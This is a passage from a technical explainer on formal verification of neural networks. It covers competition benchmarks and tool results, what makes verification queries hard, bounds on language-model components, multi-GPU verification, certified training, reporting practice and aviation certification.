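| Handwritten digits | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 |
| Small colour photographs | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 |

The tools settled more than 90 per cent of the queries in each row. The property held for 87 per cent of the digit queries but only 4 per cent of the photograph queries, so a high share of settled queries doesn't mean that the networks are safe. Some of the proofs may also be wrong, because König counted a property as proved when the tools disagreed. Several tools did not return counterexamples he could check.

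No single tool was best on every kind of network. On digit classifiers with tanh neurons, VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, settled 556 of 600 queries, while two tools that use GPUs together settled 319. On photo classifiers with tanh neurons, VeriNet settled none and the other two settled 497. It is therefore worth trying more than one verifier on a new network before concluding that a query cannot be settled.

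### What makes a query difficult

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can settle. The table compares six benchmarks and gives the average time limit for each, calculated from the total time allowed.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Average limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
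| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |

The networks in the first row have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can cut a two-dimensional region into small boxes, and even SobolBox, which relies on samples, got all 32 right. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. In the original experiments, queries on them took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. PyRAT now proves the first property for each of the 45 networks in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. NNV took at least 18.9 seconds for each on the same type of machine and failed to settle one.

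The 18 queries for VGG16, a large image classifier from 2014, allow changes ranging from a single pixel to every value in the picture. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, although the network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. A large network can be easy to verify if the permitted change has little effect on the inputs to its neurons, because most ReLUs then stay active or stay inactive throughout the region.

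#### Unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons usually matters more than the total number of neurons. Enlarging the input region makes more neurons unstable. For example, a neuron with input x1 + 0.5 is stable if x1 ranges between -0.4 and 0.4, but unstable if x1 ranges between -0.6 and 0.6.

The ReluSplitter benchmark makes networks harder without changing what they compute. Its designers take an existing network and replace stable neurons with unstable ones. Suppose that a neuron's input a always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU then simply outputs a, and a verifier needs no approximation. The same value can also be written as

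a = 2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a)

Both of these ReLUs are unstable. At a = 2 the true value is 2, but the triangle relaxation allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5. α,β-CROWN still proved all 96 true properties in this benchmark by splitting the problem into cases, while SuperSimple proved 28.

A small network can also be hard to verify because its property leaves little room for error. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, a network controls a simulated drone, and a second function measures how far the drone is from a stable state. The property is that this measure always decreases in the way stability requires. The network has six inputs and a few hundred parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, but no other tool settled more than nine.

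#### Layers other than ReLU

The traffic-sign networks round weights and neuron values to +1 or −1. This makes them fast on small devices, and the two that take the largest images classify more than 95 per cent of German signs correctly. But a neuron whose output jumps between −1 and +1 is hard to bound with straight lines. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left the other nine undecided.

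Vision transformers are difficult to verify for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply uncertain values by each other. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. They classify about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, or 61.5 per cent. The designers had filtered out properties that were easy to prove or easy to disprove, so this figure is not the share of ordinary images that are safe. ACT's recorded score of 200 may include false proofs, for the reasons given in the previous section.

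### Language models

Verification methods now work on parts of GPT-type language models and on the predictions of small recurrent ones. The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that turns each sentence into the classifier's numerical input.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses parts of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Researchers often study where an attention head attends on a single input, and the paper's method checks whether such a finding holds throughout a small region around that input. The paper examines 480 attention queries in each of the first two layers (five text samples, 12 heads and eight positions per text). A full zonotope calculation would have needed about 590,000 terms for each attention score, so the method bounds the scores directly from their formula, which takes about a second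 per sample. For the second layer, it first computes a zonotope that contains every possible output of the first layer over the region.

Those results are guarantees about attention scores inside the model. They do not bound the next word's logits, so they do not prove that the model's answer stays the same. Interval bounds beat CROWN on GPT-2, although CROWN was better on smaller models, so the method that works best on a small network may not work best on a large one.

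A guarantee about the next character exists for much smaller models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes an early experiment on two models that read text one character at a time. One was a GRU, a recurrent network that carries a summary of the text from step to step. The experiment measured how far the internal representation of one earlier character could be altered, along 16 randomly chosen directions, before the prediction might change.

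Keeping only intervals for the approximation errors gave the GRU a certified radius of zero when the altered character was 128 or more steps back. Tracking those errors through time with a zonotope still gave radii of 0.042 to 0.115 at 1,024 steps, but took 135 seconds instead of 3. In an earlier run, PGD found no input within a radius of 10 that changed the prediction when the character was at least eight steps back, so the certified radius may be around a hundred times too small. The comparison used only six text samples.

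A language model adds each word to its input before choosing the next, so even a proof about the next word would cover only one step, and a guarantee about a whole answer has to cover every step. The input region is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 pieces to a prompt. A box around their numerical representations would also contain a vast number of points that correspond to no text, and the bounds would probably be far too loose. Duong, Le and Nguyen, whose team develops NeuralSAT, are working on ZonoGPT, a type of bounding set for large GPT models.

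### Using several graphics processors

Memory also limits verification, because bound propagation must store the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds, and standard tools keep both on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two methods from the training of large models to spread the memory load over two processors.

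Tensor parallelism divides each calculation between the processors. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, this cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, the processors would have to exchange a lot of data to compute CROWN bounds for the hidden neurons, so the method uses interval bounds there instead. This moved the output bounds by about 4 to 6 in a digit classifier labelled "256×4", and by more than 700 in the deeper "256×6" version. The bounds were still sound, but an upper bound on the confidence gap is useless if it is hundreds of units too high.

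Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of the weights and collects the other half one layer at a time, discarding each layer's share after use. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single processor. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

This saving disappeared when the verifier began to split cases, because each open case needs its own slopes for the unstable neurons. For the 256×6 network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights saved almost no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who tested with only two processors, conclude that the slopes have to be divided next.

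### Training a network so that it can be verified

Instead of building a stronger verifier, developers can train a network for which simple bounds are tight. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on each training example. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. In terms of the confidence gaps, it is

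loss = log(1 + sum over rivals of exp(g_i))

The loss rises when any gap rises. If U_i is an upper bound on the gap g_i over a region, replacing each g_i with U_i gives an upper bound on the loss throughout the region. Certified training lowers this bound. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst input that an attack such as PGD finds, which may not be the worst in the region.

In the running example, the gap is −2.5 at the centre and at most −0.5 in the square, while interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The corresponding losses are 0.08, 0.47 and 1.70. Certified training with intervals would therefore keep changing this network substantially, even though it is already safe.

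#### Why loose intervals are good for training

A bound that is too loose to verify an existing network can still be useful in training, because training can change the weights that make it loose. To see how, let the weight on x2 in the running example vary:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − w x2)

The original network has w = 1. For any w between 0 and 1, the largest gap in the square is still −0.5. The interval bound is 2w − 0.5 and CROWN's bound is w − 0.5.

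| w | Largest gap | Interval bound | CROWN bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Training on the interval bound reduces w, and the bound proves the property once w is below 0.25. Training on the points found by the counterexample search would not reduce w, because the gap is largest at (1, 0), where x2 is zero and w does not affect the loss.

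The looser interval bound also responds more strongly to changes in w, falling by 2 for each unit by which w falls, whereas CROWN's bound falls by 1. Interval bounds change smoothly enough to train on, but CROWN's can jump. A common rule sets the lower slope of a ReLU to 1 if u is greater than −l, and to 0 otherwise. Both neurons in the original example have u = 2 and l = −2, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the lower bound on z_A jump between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds also need little computation, which matters because training repeats the calculation millions of times.

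This training can make the network less accurate on unaltered inputs. As w approaches zero, the network stops using x2, so it will make more mistakes if x2 helps to distinguish the classes. More generally, a network trained this way loses some useful combinations of inputs because intervals cannot represent them well.

#### Mixing two losses

A mixed loss reduces this cost. MTL-IBP, a method that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the loss at the input an attack found with the loss at the interval bounds:

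(1 − t) × attack loss + t × interval loss

The attack loss is never above the true worst loss in the region, and the interval loss is never below it. The developer chooses t, the weight on the interval loss, between 0 and 1. For the original running example with t = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70, or about 0.6. A small t mostly preserves accuracy while discouraging network weights that make the bounds very loose. One of the competition's vision transformers used the same idea, with a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss.

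A small t leaves the interval bounds fairly loose, so developers usually still need a stronger verifier after training, although the training makes the network easier to verify.

#### Results on photographs

The competition's certified-training benchmark uses six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP and describes as state of the art. Each is a convolutional network in either a standard or a wider version. α,β-CROWN checked all 10,000 test images on each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first, third and last result columns come from Ladner and colleagues. The share with a counterexample is what remains of the correctly classified images.

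| Dataset and radius | Network | Correct when unchanged | Counterexample found | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 10.92% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 10.76% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 20.36% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 21.82% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 11.04% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
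| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 9.53% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The "proved" column is the certified accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of eight grey levels misclassifies 43 per cent of the unaltered photographs, compared with 16 per cent for the one trained for two levels. These radii are measured in the L-infinity norm, so the figures are not directly comparable with the L2 results for Lipschitz-constrained networks.

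We cannot tell which CIFAR-10 network is safer at 2/255 because some images remain undecided. The true share of images that are correctly classified and safe is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the standard network, and between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent for the wide one. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but a better verifier could reverse that order.

Queries at a larger radius can time out less often. About 1.3 per cent timed out at 8/255, compared with 6.6 and 14.3 per cent at 2/255. This is probably because each network was trained for its own radius, and training for a large radius has to put more weight on the interval loss.

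Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out without an answer. At 1,000 seconds each, those queries alone used about 35 days of computing time. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if establishing the guarantees takes an unreasonable amount of computation.

He chose 60 of these queries for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones. Of the 60, 18 had timed out in his own tests. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of those two, but proved no images safe. For networks of this kind, the unsolved problem is proving that the remaining safe images are safe.

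### How to report results on a test set

A reader needs to know what happened to every test image. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, a complete result would be:

| Outcome | Images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 1,646 |
| Correct, but a counterexample exists | 1,092 |
| Correct and proved safe | 6,604 |
| Correct, but undecided | 658 |

The first two rows contain the images on which the network is known to fail somewhere in the region. The third gives the certified accuracy, and the fourth is the most that a better verifier could add to it. Leaving misclassified images out of the total would raise the proved share from 66 to 79 per cent, so the report has to state which images it counts.

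The table should also list the norm and radius, the tool and its version, the time limit and the hardware. If the designers removed images before the test, they should say how many and why. Verification is slow, so many studies check only 100 or 200 images, which adds statistical uncertainty. If the property is proved for 66 per cent of 200 randomly chosen images, the share for the whole population could plausibly be about 7 percentage points higher or lower. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1 point.

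When a network is checked for several kinds of properties, a separate table for each kind is more informative than one total. A network might satisfy every robustness query and fail most monotonicity queries. A total would hide this, and the failed properties may be the ones that matter for safety.

### Use in aviation

Aviation is a natural application for verification because aircraft makers already have to justify safety-critical software to certification authorities. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed the benchmark on estimating the remaining life of components to encourage cooperation between verification researchers and the industry. Airlines could use these estimates to service parts when their condition requires it instead of at fixed intervals. The estimates could also inform pilots about the state of the aircraft during a flight.

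The company's queries cover robustness, output ranges and monotonicity. The monotonicity queries shift readings by 5 to 20 per cent and require the estimate to move in the right direction. Seven tools in the 2026 competition settled all 62 queries.

A second Collins Aerospace benchmark has about 1.2 million inputs, compared with at most 800 in the first. Four tools settled its six queries, but every answer was a counterexample, so the result doesn't show whether they could prove a property with that many inputs.

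Another benchmark tests a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so that the only inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. The property to prove is that the controller stays within a stated error of a simpler, piecewise linear model that engineers can analyse. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, and the property held in 59. Where it holds, if the simpler model is safe even with that error added, engineers can conclude that the controller is also safe for the scenes the generator can produce.

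Certification authorities require high-assurance design and verification methods for safety-critical functions. Collins Aerospace calls checking a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that it has no unintended functions. In April 2023, the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint technical report on formal methods for "learning assurance", the evidence that a developer has found and corrected errors in a learning process. The report is a study of how such methods could contribute to approval. A successful proof does not by itself certify a system, because the applicant must also show that the verified properties express the aircraft's safety requirements, that the input ranges cover its real operating conditions, and that the installed software computes the network that was verified.
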